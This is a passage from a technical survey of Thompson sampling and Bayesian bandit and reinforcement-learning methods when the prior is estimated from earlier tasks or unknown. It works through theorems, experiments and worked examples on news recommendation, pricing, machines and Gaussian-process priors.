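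Jiang and Zhu bound the regret for fixed parameters, whereas Hong and colleagues bounded Bayes regret for their hierarchical Thompson sampling. With $T$ rounds per task on average, and without constants and logarithms, the stated rate for EBMUCB is

$$d^{3/2}N\sqrt{KT}+d^2\sqrt{KNT}.$$

The second term accounts for having to learn the shared mean, and it shrinks to zero per task as $N$ grows. The rate for EBMTS is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$. But the full bound contains a multiplier with a term proportional to $N$, which the stated rate treats as a constant. The full bound per task therefore grows as more tasks of the same length are added, so it doesn't establish that sharing information helps. The proof also assumes that $\Sigma_k$ and the noise variance are known, so it doesn't cover estimating the covariance, which is the algorithms' main novelty.

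Jiang and Zhu's evidence for the two algorithms comes from simulations with ten tasks, five actions and three features, and from tests on data about robot movements, older people's activities, film ratings and the shapes of printed capital letters. Both algorithms had lower regret than methods that learn each task separately, and than an earlier method that assumes tasks differ in only a few parameters. They outperformed the earlier method even in a simulation where its assumption was true. They also did well in a task that received only a tenth as many customers as the others.

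However, the design of these tests favours the new algorithms. For the robot, film and letter data, Jiang and Zhu fitted a model to the real records and generated the parameters of related tasks from it, so the tasks shared a prior by construction. The results show that sharing information between tasks helps. But Jiang and Zhu didn't test their algorithms against hierarchical Thompson sampling with a fixed covariance, so the results don't separate the benefit of estimating the covariance from that of learning the shared mean.

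## News recommendation: a trained sequence model in place of a stated prior

Estimating a prior is manageable when each task has one unknown effect, as at ASOS, or a few normally distributed parameters. It is harder for a news site that publishes new articles every day, even with click records for thousands of old ones. Headlines are evidence about how many readers will click, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of click rates given a headline. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict clicks and use its predictions in place of a prior.

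### The table of potential outcomes

A task is one day's set of $K$ new articles, shown to $T$ visitors in turn. Each visitor either would or would not click on each article if the site showed it to them. These $K\times T$ answers form the *table of potential outcomes*. With three articles and five visitors, the site might know this much after the third visitor:

| | Visitor 1 | Visitor 2 | Visitor 3 | Visitor 4 | Visitor 5 |
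|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 1 | ? | 0 | ? | ? |
| Article B | ? | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| Article C | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A 1 means a click and a 0 means no click. Under full feedback, the site would see every entry in the first three columns, but under bandit feedback it sees only one entry per column, so with ten articles it never sees more than a tenth of the table.

Cai and colleagues treat the missing entries, rather than the click rates $\theta$, as the unknown quantity. Someone with the complete table could average each row and pick the best article without using $\theta$.

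### Filling in the missing entries

Before the task, the site trains a sequence model. Its input is a headline and the outcomes so far for that article, and its output is the probability that the next visitor clicks. Training minimizes the log loss on past articles, which is the sum of $-\ln(\text{probability the model gave to what happened})$. The model then stays fixed, and the site does the following for each visitor:

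1. Copy the real outcomes so far into an empty table.
2. In each row, fill one missing entry with a random 1 or 0, using the model's click probability. Add this entry to the model's input and continue until the row is full.
3. Average each row and show the article with the highest average.
4. Record the visitor's real response and discard the generated entries.

A small example shows why this is Thompson sampling. Suppose click rates follow a uniform prior. After $s$ clicks in $t$ showings, a perfect model assigns probability $(s+1)/(t+2)$ to a click on the next showing. If the site has shown an article once and got a click, the first generated entry is a click with probability 2/3. The second is a click with probability 3/4 if the first was a click and 1/2 if it was not. Among the first three generated entries, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 clicks are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

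With more entries, the probability of $k$ generated clicks stays proportional to $k+1$. In a long row, the fraction of clicks therefore has density $2\theta$, the Beta(2,1) posterior for the click rate after one click, so averaging the row amounts to drawing a click rate from the posterior. If the only other article has a known rate of 0.6, both methods show the new one with probability about $1-0.6^2=0.64$.

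The same argument works for any distribution. Multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct joint probability of all the missing entries, so the completed table is a draw from the posterior over tables. The probability that an article is best in the completed table is therefore its posterior probability of being best. If the model has the Beta form, minimizing log loss is the same as maximizing the marginal likelihood, as in empirical Bayes. A neural network can also compute the Beta parameters from the headline, or replace the Beta form altogether.

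Each generated entry has to feed into the next prediction. If the site generated 500 independent entries at 2/3, their average would always be close to 2/3 and the method would be almost greedy. If it generated only one entry per article, it would explore too much. Even with two articles known to have rates of 0.7 and 0.5, and ties broken at random, it would keep showing the worse one 40% of the time. Cai and colleagues tested both shortcuts with the same trained model, and both had much higher regret than the full method.

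### From prediction error to regret

Let $\delta$ be the model's excess log loss, meaning its expected log loss over the $T$ outcomes of a new article minus that of a perfect model. For rewards between 0 and 1, Cai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Bayes regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{KT\ln K}{2}}+T\sqrt{\frac{K\delta}{2}}.$$

The theorem assumes that articles are independent of one another and that the order of visitors doesn't matter. The model can be of any kind.

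The proof compares the real world with a simulated one in which the model's predictions are correct. In the simulated world, the algorithm is Thompson sampling with the right prior, so Russo and Van Roy's bound gives the first term. Any policy's expected regret differs between the two worlds by at most $T$ times the total variation distance between them, and that distance is at most $\sqrt{K\delta/2}$.

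In this theorem's bound, the loss from a wrong prior grows with $T$, but in the bound of Simchowitz and colleagues it grows with $T^2$. The results are compatible because this theorem bounds total regret, while theirs bounds the extra regret over Thompson sampling with the correct prior. This theorem's bound is also uninformative in their worst case, where there are far more actions than rounds.

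With ten articles and 1,000 visitors, the first term is 107, as in the shop example. The second is smaller only if $\delta$, summed over all 1,000 predictions for an article, is below 0.0023. A simple model can achieve this if the true prior is a Beta distribution with two unknown parameters. Fitting them to $n$ complete past records gives a $\delta$ of about $1/n$, so 9,000 articles would bring the second term down to about 24. No such formula exists for a network that reads headlines. The site can't measure $\delta$ because it doesn't know the loss of a perfect model. It can only test which of two models is better on held-out articles.

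The second term does not shrink relative to $T$ as the task gets longer, and Cai and colleagues give an example in which this is unavoidable. "Safe" articles have a click rate of 1/2. "Risky" articles have a click rate of 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, but the model gives 3/4 a probability of only $1/T^2$. Thompson sampling then almost never shows a risky article. With one article of each type, it loses an average of 1/8 of a click per visitor, however many visitors there are.

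This example confirms that the loss can persist, but it doesn't confirm the size of the bound, because the example's excess loss is so large that the bound exceeds $T$. If only one risky article in a hundred had the high rate, the average loss over 1,000 visitors would be about 2.5, while the bound's second term would be about 200.

### Experiments with headlines

Cai and colleagues trained the model on 9,122 articles from a Microsoft news dataset and tested it on another 2,280. Each task had ten test articles, and the results are averages over 500 tasks. The model combined DistilBERT, a small language model that processed the headline, with a summary of the article's clicks so far. To save computation, it generated 500 entries per article instead of a full row, and generating more made little difference.

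The versions that read headlines had the lowest regret, but the improvement over Thompson sampling with a uniform prior was "modest". The experiment probably understates the benefit, because Cai and colleagues shifted all the click rates to centre on 0.5, the mean of the uniform prior. With real click rates, that prior would start from a badly wrong estimate. However, they also used the test articles to decide when to stop training, which slightly favours the trained models.

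A simulation with a known prior, a mixture of two Beta distributions, was a cleaner test. The network learned from 2,500 past actions without being given the prior's form, and its regret was nearly as low as that of Thompson sampling with the true prior.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, extended the method to visitors with known features. The method now fits a policy, a rule that picks an article for each type of visitor, to the completed table. The second term of the regret bound doubles, and the theorem assumes that the site knows the distribution of visitor features. The experiments used real headlines and clicks generated by a formula. In tasks with ten articles and 500 visitors, the method had lower regret than greedy or partly random use of the same model, and than linear methods that ignored the headlines. Models trained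 on fewer headlines had higher log loss and higher regret, as the theorem suggests.

### Predicting outcomes or predicting the best action

A *decision-pretrained transformer*, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts the best action directly from the history of a task. Sampling actions from the predicted probabilities is also Thompson sampling if the predictions are perfect, and it avoids generating a table for each visitor. Cai and colleagues compared this approach with predicting outcomes, using nearly identical networks. With 2,500 past actions for training, the two performed similarly, but with 25, predicting outcomes was much better. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because knowing which action is best provides less information than knowing everyone's rewards.

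Training on best actions also requires knowing which action was best in each past task. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) removes this requirement by giving more weight in training to the better actions in the records. On bandits with linear rewards, its model had training curves similar to those of a model trained on the best actions.

### Incomplete records of past tasks

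Cai and colleagues used complete rows for past articles in their experiments, but a real site has a long record only for articles it showed often. They suggest filling the gaps by resampling each article's recorded outcomes. This is risky for short records. If the site showed an article once and got a click, resampling produces a row of 500 clicks, and a model trained on such rows learns that a click on the first showing guarantees a click on every later one.

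Zhang and colleagues resampled from 1,000 outcomes per article and assumed that the site had chosen articles at random. If an algorithm chose them based on earlier clicks, resampling reproduces the downward bias that Nie and colleagues found in averages of adaptively collected data. Based on the likelihood argument of Adusumilli and colleagues, it may be better to train on each article's real outcomes in order and stop where the record ends. This avoids the bias if the rule that chose the articles used only recorded information and the model can represent the true distribution.

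### When new tasks differ from old ones

In the 2024 experiments, the training and test articles came from the same pool, but a real site's readers and topics change. The regret bound still holds after a change if $\delta$ is the excess loss on the *new* articles, but held-out old articles no longer indicate how large $\delta$ is.

Underestimating an article's click rate can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose one article has a known click rate of 0.5, and the model treats the click rates of local sports articles as draws from Beta(20,80), which has a mean of 0.2. If a local team starts winning and the true rate rises to 0.7, the chance that Thompson sampling shows the sports article is less than one in a billion per visitor. The site loses 0.2 clicks per visitor, or 200 over 1,000 visitors. Now suppose the model uses Beta(70,30), which has a mean of 0.7, and the true rate falls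 to 0.2. The estimate drops to 0.5 after about 67 showings, by which point the site has lost about 20 clicks. Retraining on recent records corrects the overestimate but not the underestimate, because the records contain no showings of the articles whose rates the model underestimated.

*In-Context Curiosity* (Yang and Chen, 2025) tested decision-pretrained transformers on bandits with noisier rewards than in training. Regret rose with the noise, and rose more when the training data came mostly from an expert who already favoured the best action. The paper then added a training bonus for choosing actions whose rewards a second model predicted poorly. The bonus limited the rise in regret, but its advantage shrank as the noise increased further.

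*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer trained on a mixture of easy and hard tasks keeps the best possible rate of prediction error when the task distribution shifts by a limited amount. The paper measures the shift by chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if the new distribution includes tasks that could not occur in training. The result offers some reassurance about prediction, but it doesn't cover a decision-maker whose own choices determine the data, so it doesn't rule out the trap in the sports example.

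Another response is to train on such a broad range of tasks that most new ones fall within it. TabPFN and TabICL are networks trained on huge numbers of artificial datasets to predict one column of a table from the others. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) uses TabICL for Thompson sampling without any past tasks from the same source. It estimates TabICL's uncertainty from how much the predictions change each time the amount of data doubles. On average, the method ranked first on nonlinear simulated problems and on bandits built from classification datasets. But its regret bound averages over tasks drawn from the network's training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a task unlike those.

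In *Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Gupta, Tavker and colleagues instead give the network a random resample of the task's data each round and take the action with the highest prediction. On a handwritten-digit problem with 10,000 rounds, this method's regret was 1,453, compared with 1,793 for greedy use of the same network. On two easy datasets, the greedy rule did slightly better. They warn that performance may fall if the task doesn't match the network's training.

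Using old data safely requires some limit on how much has changed. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes a known limit on the change in each action's average reward, and calls this assumption "information-theoretically necessary". A news site could estimate such a limit by showing a random article to a small share of visitors. With ten articles and 1,000 visitors a day, randomizing for 1% of visitors would show each article about once a day. If every day has one local sports article, a month of these showings would produce about 21 clicks on those articles instead of the expected 6, and the site would lose a few clicks a day.

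## Tasks in which actions change the state

In the tasks so far, an action affected only what the decision-maker earned and learned in that round. In other tasks, it also affects which situation comes next. For example, if a shop offers a customer a free trial, the customer may come back as a subscriber, and the shop then has different options. A *Markov decision process* describes tasks of this kind. At each step, the decision-maker sees the current *state*, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action.

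Suppose each customer visits the shop five times. When an ordinary customer visits, the shop can sell a single item for a profit of 1 or offer a free trial, which earns nothing that day. The trial turns the customer into a subscriber, who brings an average profit of $g$ on each later visit. Each customer's visits form an *episode* of five steps, and a task consists of many episodes with the same unknown $g$. If $g=2$, offering the trial on the first visit earns $4\times2=8$ per customer on average, while a shop that considers only immediate rewards never offers the trial and earns 5.

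### How a wrong prior can hide a whole region

Thompson sampling extends to these tasks. In the version described in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner draws a complete decision process from the posterior at the start of each episode. It then computes the best *policy* (a rule that assigns an action to each state) for that process and follows that policy until the episode ends.

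Keeping one posterior draw for the whole episode helps when a valuable state is several steps away. Suppose the learner must choose the same unusual action five times in a row to reach that state, and half of the posterior draws favour that action. The learner reaches it in half of the episodes if it keeps one draw per episode, but in only one in 32 if it takes a fresh draw at every step.

Now suppose the shop's prior for $g$ is $\mathcal N(0.75,0.01)$, but the true value is 2. The trial is worth offering only if $g$ exceeds 1.25, which is five standard deviations above the prior mean. The shop therefore offers it to about one customer in 3.5 million and loses 3 on each of the others.

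A narrow prior had the same effect on a single action in the bandit problem. Here it also prevents the shop from learning about any state that can only be reached through that action. If the shop could sell subscribers ten further services, it would learn nothing about any of them, even if its prior for those services were correct. A wrong belief about how to reach a state is enough to cause this. A shop that knows $g$ exactly but wrongly believes that customers refuse trials also doesn't offer them.

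*A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) tested several Bayesian algorithms with a prior concentrated on uniform transition probabilities, although the true probabilities were not uniform. The algorithm that collected the most reward under a reasonable prior collected the least under this one. The algorithm that moved from last to first was designed to protect against bad cases instead of approximating the best Bayesian policy.

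### A prior on the values of actions

A learner with many similar tasks could try to learn the prior over rewards and transition probabilities. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* takes a shorter route and learns a prior over how valuable each action is. Let there be $N$ tasks, each with $M$ episodes of $H$ steps, so that a task has $T=MH$ rounds. There are $S$ states and $K$ actions. The *optimal action value* $Q_h(s,a)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies

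$$Q_h(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a')\big],\qquad Q_{H+1}=0,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. In the shop with $g=2$, offering the trial on the first visit has value 8. Selling an item has value 7, because the shop can still offer the trial on the second visit.

The paper assumes that these values are linear in $d$ known features $\phi_h(s,a)$ of the state and action. For task $n$,

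$$Q_{n,h}(s,a)=\phi_h(s,a)^\top\theta_{n,h},\qquad \theta_{n,h}\sim\mathcal N(m_h,\Sigma_h).$$

The normal prior is on the parameters $\theta_{n,h}$, with a separate mean $m_h$ and covariance $\Sigma_h$ for each step $h$ of the episode. All tasks share these means and covariances, which the learner doesn't know. There is no prior on the rewards or transition probabilities themselves.

This way, the learner does not have to model how customers move between states. But a draw from the prior may not correspond to any possible decision process. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $H$, but a draw from a normal prior can.

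### Learning that prior from earlier tasks

The benchmark is a learner that knows $m_h$ and $\Sigma_h$. Before each episode, it works backwards:

1. For the last step, treat past rewards as noisy observations of the action values. Combine them with the prior by the Gaussian update, and draw $\theta_H$ from the result.
2. For the step before, replace each past reward by the reward plus the highest drawn value in the state that followed. Update and draw again, and continue back to the first step.
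3. During the episode, always take the action with the highest drawn value.

The designer chooses the noise variance in these updates, so the result only approximates a true posterior. The benchmark also starts every task with a wide prior centred on zero and switches to the true prior once its data contain enough information about every parameter.

If only the means are unknown, the algorithm MTSRL proceeds as follows:

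1. Use the wide prior throughout the first tasks, about $H^2$ of them.
2. After each task, estimate its parameters by least squares, again working back from the last step.
3. Average the estimates from all earlier tasks to get a prior mean for each step.
4. In the next task, explore with the wide prior, then switch to the estimated means and the known covariances.

MTSRL⁺ makes three changes to handle unknown covariances. It uses the wide prior for about $H^2M^2$ tasks, estimates each task's parameters from the exploratory episodes alone, and then widens its covariance estimates as the pricing algorithm does.

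The next table gives the bounds over all $N$ tasks, without constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of tasks after which the bound on the extra regret from not knowing the prior falls below the regret bound for using the wide prior in every task.

| Quantity | Bound | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the benchmark | $NH^3S^{3/2}\sqrt{KM}$ | – |
| Cost of not knowing the means | $H^4S^{3/2}\sqrt{KMN}$ | $H^2$ |
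| Cost of not knowing means and covariances | $H^4S^{3/2}\sqrt{KM^3N}$ | $H^2M^2$ |

With five steps per episode and 200 episodes per task, the thresholds are 25 tasks and one million tasks. The full expression for the larger threshold also contains a factor of $10^8d^5$ and terms for the noise and the prior variances. For $H=1$, the bounds depend on $N$ and the length of a task exactly as the pricing bounds do. The proof has the same weakness as the pricing proof, in that it aligns the two learners' posterior means but not their covariances.

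### What the bounds leave open

The benchmark's regret bound is of the same order as the bound for a learner with no useful prior, so the theorems show that the learner approaches the benchmark but don't prove that the benchmark is better than ignoring earlier tasks. The paper also applies the benchmark bound to the general linear model, but proves it only when every state and action has a separate parameter and the parameters are uncorrelated.

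The claim that exploration is short has a more serious problem. It assumes that each visit to a state provides information about all $d$ parameters of that step. This is impossible when there is more than one parameter, because a visit gives only one number. In the linear bandit, the learner could meet a weaker condition by choosing actions in varied directions, but here it must first reach the right states. If it reaches some state in only one episode in 1,000, it never visits that state in 82% of 200-episode tasks. If some parameter can be learned only there, the algorithm explores for the whole of those tasks and never uses the learned prior in them.

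The proof also treats the least-squares estimates as unbiased, but they are biased upward for steps before the last. Each of these estimates uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the higher estimate averages 0.56. This error has the same sign in every task, so averaging over more tasks doesn't remove it.

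### A simulated recommender

The evidence that a learned prior helps comes from a simulation. A recommender chose five of ten products, one at a time, and earned a reward for each one the customer liked. The state was the list of likes and dislikes so far, which affected the chance that the customer would like the next product. Each customer was a task with 200 episodes, and every episode began with an empty list, so a "customer" here is closer to a type of customer.

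The assumptions were deliberately false, since the true action values were neither linear in the features nor normally distributed. MTSRL⁺ still performed about as well as the benchmark after a short exploration phase. At 200 customers, a learner without a learned prior had 32% more regret than MTSRL⁺. (The paper's settings mention only 100 customers.) A bandit algorithm that learned a prior but ignored its actions' effect on later recommendations did well at first, then fell behind even the learner without a learned prior.

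MTSRL⁺ slightly outperformed the benchmark. The paper attributes this partly to widening and partly to errors in the benchmark's "true prior", which was itself an approximation based on a normal distribution fitted to computed action values.

The gain appeared long before the million tasks in the theorem, but the experiment also departed from the theory. Its noise setting never exceeded 0.2, while the formula in the benchmark theorem would require a setting above one million for a problem of this size. The simulation made all ten products interchangeable in advance, so the prior contained no information about which product to recommend first. The learner could learn only the general level and spread of the action values from earlier customers. It would learn more from real customers who share favourite products.

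### When the state is hidden

In many tasks, the learner can't see the state. A doctor sees symptoms instead of the disease, and a shop sees purchases but not whether a customer is about to leave. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, models such tasks. After each action, the learner receives an observation that may depend on the state but need not reveal it.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that their bound of $2T^2\varepsilon B$ on the effect of a wrong prior carries over "almost verbatim" to tasks in which actions change the state, if the expected reward at every step lies within a range of width $B$, whatever the state. The proof is the same when states are hidden.

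The bound improves if the learner draws only once per episode. Each episode then counts as one round with a reward range of $HB$, and the bound becomes $2M^2\varepsilon HB$, which is smaller by a factor of $H$. With 200 episodes of five steps, the bound is informative for $\varepsilon$ below 1/400 instead of 1/2,000.

Unbounded rewards are a bigger problem here than in bandits, where the prior on the average rewards limits how bad an action is likely to be. In a control problem, such as keeping a vehicle on course, a policy based on the wrong prior can lead to states that the correct policy would never visit, where the losses can be far larger. Simchowitz and colleagues' general bound therefore depends on the rewards of both policies.

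### Priors that the usual actions cannot tell apart

The bound specifies how close an estimated prior must be to the true prior, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate it. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that estimating the prior may be much harder in a POMDP, and an example with a machine shows why.

A factory receives a new machine for each task and uses it for ten shifts. The machine is either sound or worn, and the operator can't see which. At normal speed, both kinds earn 1 per shift. At high speed, a sound machine earns 2 per shift, while a worn one breaks immediately and earns nothing from then on. The probability that a machine is worn is 10% under one prior and 60% under the other.

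If 10% of machines are worn, running every machine fast earns an average of $0.9\times20=18$ per machine, compared with 10 at normal speed. If 60% are worn, running them all fast earns an average of only 8, so the best plan is to run every machine at normal speed. An operator who believes the share is 60% when it is actually 10%, and plans optimally for that belief, loses an average of 8 per machine. Both priors predict the same earnings at normal speed, so the operator could not discover the mistake from the records of a million machines. If wear were visible, the records of a hundred machines would be enough to correct it, without running any of them fast.

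The earlier section on short tasks described priors that no policy could distinguish, and confusing them did not reduce an optimal planner's expected reward. The two priors in the factory predict the same observations only under the operator's usual actions, so confusing them can lead to large losses. Thompson sampling would reveal the mistake, because it would draw "sound" for over 99% of machines at some point during the ten shifts. But if 60% of the machines really were worn, it would break nearly all of the worn ones.

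Random exploration doesn't always help. Suppose a lock has two buttons, opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses, and gives no sign of progress before that. There are about a million sequences, and each episode tests one. If a light showed whether each press was correct, the learner would need at most 21 episodes. *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) proves that regret growing exponentially with the episode length $H$ is unavoidable in general, even when the prior is known. Regret grows only polynomially if there are enough kinds of observation and they provide enough information about the hidden states.

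Knowing the prior helps most in the lock problem, where the prior is also hardest to learn. If every lock in a series opens with one of the same two sequences, a learner that knows both needs at most two episodes per lock. A learner that doesn't know them and has 200 episodes per lock opens only about one lock in 5,200 by trying different sequences. Until it opens one, its failures only rule out the sequences it has tried, and priors that favour different untried sequences remain equally plausible.

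### One long task needs much less from the prior

The prior can be much less accurate when states are visible and a single task never ends. Gopalan and Mannor (2014), in *Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, study a version of Thompson sampling that draws new parameters each time the process returns to its starting state. They require the prior to give enough weight to models close to the truth. Specifically, the total prior weight on models that $k$ such cycles of data could hardly distinguish from the truth may shrink as $k$ grows, but no faster than some power of $1/k$.

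Under this and several technical conditions, the number of rounds in which the learner departs from the best policy is, with high probability and for large enough $T$, at most

$$C_0+C_1\log T.$$

With finitely many candidate models, any positive prior weight on the true one is enough, and the size of that weight doesn't affect $C_1$. A poor prior can still make $C_0$ very large.

Gopalan and Mannor rule out permanent traps by assuming that the process always returns to its starting state, whichever candidate policy the learner follows. How quickly the learner corrects a wrong prior then depends on what it can observe under its policies. In their example of a queue, the learner chooses between fast and slow service without knowing how often new packets arrive. It learns the arrival rate under either choice, so it corrects a wrong prior quickly. In the shop, however, the learner finds out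 nothing about subscribers by selling single items.

Suppose the shop considers two values of $g$, the true value 2 and a false value 0.75, and gives the true value a prior weight of one in a million. The shop will then offer its first trial after about a million customers. In an endless task, that delay happens once. If each task has 200 customers and the shop starts every task with the same prior, it offers a trial in about one task in 5,000 and loses about 600 in each of the others.

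## A single task with no earlier tasks to learn from

A shop entering an unfamiliar market or a laboratory tuning a new kind of machine may have no earlier tasks from which to estimate a prior. It can still write down several plausible priors and check how well each one predicts new observations.

### Several candidate priors for an unknown curve

Suppose a shop can charge any price in a range, and the curve relating its profit to the price is unknown. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole curves. Before any sales, the possible profit curves vary widely. After the shop measures its profit at two prices, only curves that pass close to both measurements remain likely, so these curves nearly agree at those prices and differ more between and beyond them. Formally, the profits at any finite set of prices have a joint normal distribution. The prior consists of a mean curve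 and a *kernel*, which gives the covariance between the profits at any two prices and so determines whether the curves are smooth or jagged.

Experts may disagree about both. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Unknown Prior*, assume that the decision-maker has a list of $M$ candidate priors and that the true one is on it. Their algorithm, PE-GP-UCB, rejects candidates as it goes. In each round it does the following:

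1. For each remaining prior $p$, compute the posterior mean $\mu_p(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p(x)$ at every point $x$.
2. Find the point and the prior with the highest upper bound $\mu_p(x)+\beta\sigma_p(x)$, and try that point.
3. Subtract the mean that this prior predicted from the observed value.
4. Add up the prior's errors over all the rounds in which it supplied the highest bound. Reject the prior if the total is larger than noise and its own uncertainty $\beta\sigma_p$ can explain.

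The multiplier $\beta$ is large enough that, with high probability, the real curve stays within $\beta$ standard deviations of the true prior's predictions. When it does, no check eliminates the true prior.

Let $\gamma_T$ be the most information that $T$ observations could provide about the curve under any candidate, and let $b$ be a limit on the curve's height. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

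$$Mb+\beta\sqrt{M\gamma_T T},$$

apart from a smaller term for the noise. The bound for a known prior is of order $\beta\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, so in a long task an unknown prior multiplies the bound by $\sqrt M$ if all the candidates have the same $\gamma_T$. For eleven candidates, this factor is 3.3.

### Why a wrong prior can stay on the list

The algorithm can keep regret low without identifying the true prior. While the true prior is on the list, the highest upper bound is at least as high as the curve's real maximum, so the reward lost in a round is at most the difference between that bound and the real value at the chosen point. This difference is the selected prior's uncertainty $\beta\sigma_p$ plus the amount by which its mean overestimates the curve there. The algorithm rejects priors that predict badly. As long as the selected prior predicts well, its overestimates stay small and its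 uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, so regret stays low even if that prior is wrong.

In the earlier choice between an action worth 0.5 and an uncertain one, the candidate priors are $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$, the noise variance is 1 and $\beta=2$. The uncertain action's upper bound is 2 under the wide prior and 0.2 under the narrow one, so the algorithm tries it because of the wide prior. Suppose the narrow prior is correct and the rewards average about 0. The wide prior also has a mean of 0, so it fits these rewards and the algorithm never rejects it. But the upper bound under the wide prior falls to 0.5 after 15 trials, and the algorithm switches to the other action, having lost about 7.5 in reward.

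If the uncertain action is really worth 1, the wide prior again leads the algorithm to try it in the first round. The narrow prior, which alone would have trapped Thompson sampling, never supplies the highest bound, so the algorithm never tests or rejects that prior. As Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) point out in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, the priors left at the end are not necessarily reasonable. The protection also depends entirely on which priors are on the list. If the list held only the narrow prior, the upper bound for the uncertain action would be 0.2 and the algorithm would never try it.

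### Tests against other ways of choosing

Ziomek and colleagues compared PE-GP-UCB with maximum likelihood and with a fully Bayesian method that averages the upper bounds of all the priors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. In one test, ten of the eleven candidate priors each put a tall hill in a different place, and the search range excluded the real hill half of the time. PE-GP-UCB had the lowest regret over 30 runs, while maximum likelihood kept selecting the same wrong prior. The likelihood depends only on the points visited so far, and a wrong prior can fit those well. Guarantees that maximum likelihood finds the true prior require observations spread densely over the whole range, which an efficient search avoids.

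A second test used temperatures from more than 50 sensors in an office. The goal was to pick the hottest sensor every ten minutes on Sunday 14 March 2004, with one candidate prior from each of the previous thirteen days. Maximum likelihood chose the prior from the previous Sunday, 7 March. Ziomek and colleagues found that their algorithm mostly used the priors from 4 and 12 March and did better. The fully Bayesian method came second.

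Later evidence is less favourable to rejection. Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani compared it with a version of Thompson sampling that keeps a hyperprior over the candidates and, like HierTS, draws a new prior every round. In a simulation with six kernels, the rejection methods eliminated at most about one prior on average over 500 rounds. PE-GP-UCB chose the kernel with the most jagged curves in over 96% of rounds, because that kernel leaves the most uncertainty between observations and so has the highest upper bounds. The rejection methods used the true prior about 17% of the time, no better than chance. The hyperprior method used it 63% of the time and had much lower regret, close to that of Thompson sampling with the true prior. In another simulation, as the number of candidates $M$ rose from 5 to 16, regret grew roughly with $\sqrt M$ for the rejection methods and hardly at all for the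 hyperprior method.

Differences between the two sets of tests may explain the results. The functions or search ranges changed over time in the earlier tests but not in the later ones. Six kernels can also produce similar predictions, whereas a prior with a hill in the wrong place is clearly wrong once the algorithm samples there. The simulations also suited the hyperprior method, because the true prior was drawn at random from the hyperprior. On temperature, traffic and rainfall data, where this may not be true, the method still had the lowest regret or came within one standard error of it.

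The guarantee for rejection is more robust because it holds whichever listed prior is true. The guarantee for the hyperprior method is an average over a known hyperprior, and it contains a term of order $M\sqrt T$, which grows faster with $M$ than the simulations suggest. Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani wrote a new proof of it after finding errors in two earlier proofs.

### Planning for the worst prior

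If no list of candidate priors is likely to contain the true one, the decision-maker can look for a policy that limits regret whatever the truth is. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, prove that the lowest regret such a policy can guarantee equals the optimal Bayes regret under the hardest prior, when the decision-maker knows that prior.

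Let $x$ be the complete table of what would happen for every action in every round, and let $R_T(\pi,x)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ against the best single action for that table. The minimax theorem states that

$$\inf_\pi\,\sup_x\,R_T(\pi,x)=\sup_P\,\min_\pi\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}\big[R_T(\pi,x)\big].$$

On the left, the decision-maker chooses a policy and then faces the worst table for it. On the right, the prior $P$ is the worst possible, but the decision-maker learns it before choosing a policy. The right-hand side can't be larger, because a policy's average regret under any prior is at most its regret on the worst table. The theorem proves that the two sides are equal, and the proof requires only a finite number of actions.

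The theorem turns a bound on Bayes regret that holds for every prior into a guarantee that needs no prior. Russo and Van Roy's information argument gives such a bound, $\sqrt{KT\ln K/2}$, which holds even for priors under which customers' behaviour changes from day to day. For ten advertisements and 1,000 customers, this is about 107 lost sales. By the theorem, for any limit even slightly above this bound, some policy keeps lost sales within that limit whatever the customers do. Lattimore and Szepesvári refine the argument to get $\sqrt{2KT}$, which is smaller when there are more than 54 actions.

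But the theorem doesn't provide the policy, and solving the problem for the worst prior may not be enough to find it. In a one-round example, one of two boxes contains a prize worth 1. The worst prior gives each box a probability of 1/2. Every choice then loses 1/2 on average, so "always open the left box" is optimal for that prior, but it loses 1 if the prize is in the right box. Only tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected loss of 1/2 wherever the prize is, and the Bayesian calculation gives no reason to prefer the coin to the left box.

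The guarantee also doesn't depend on what the shop already knows, so a policy designed for the worst prior may do no better when the shop has a good idea of which advertisement is best.

### When the decision-maker doesn't see the reward

The theorem also covers *partial monitoring*, where an action may reveal less than its own reward. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, describe such a problem with two tables, one for the loss of each action under each outcome and one for the signal that the decision-maker sees instead. Their example of a spam filter combines the two tables as follows:

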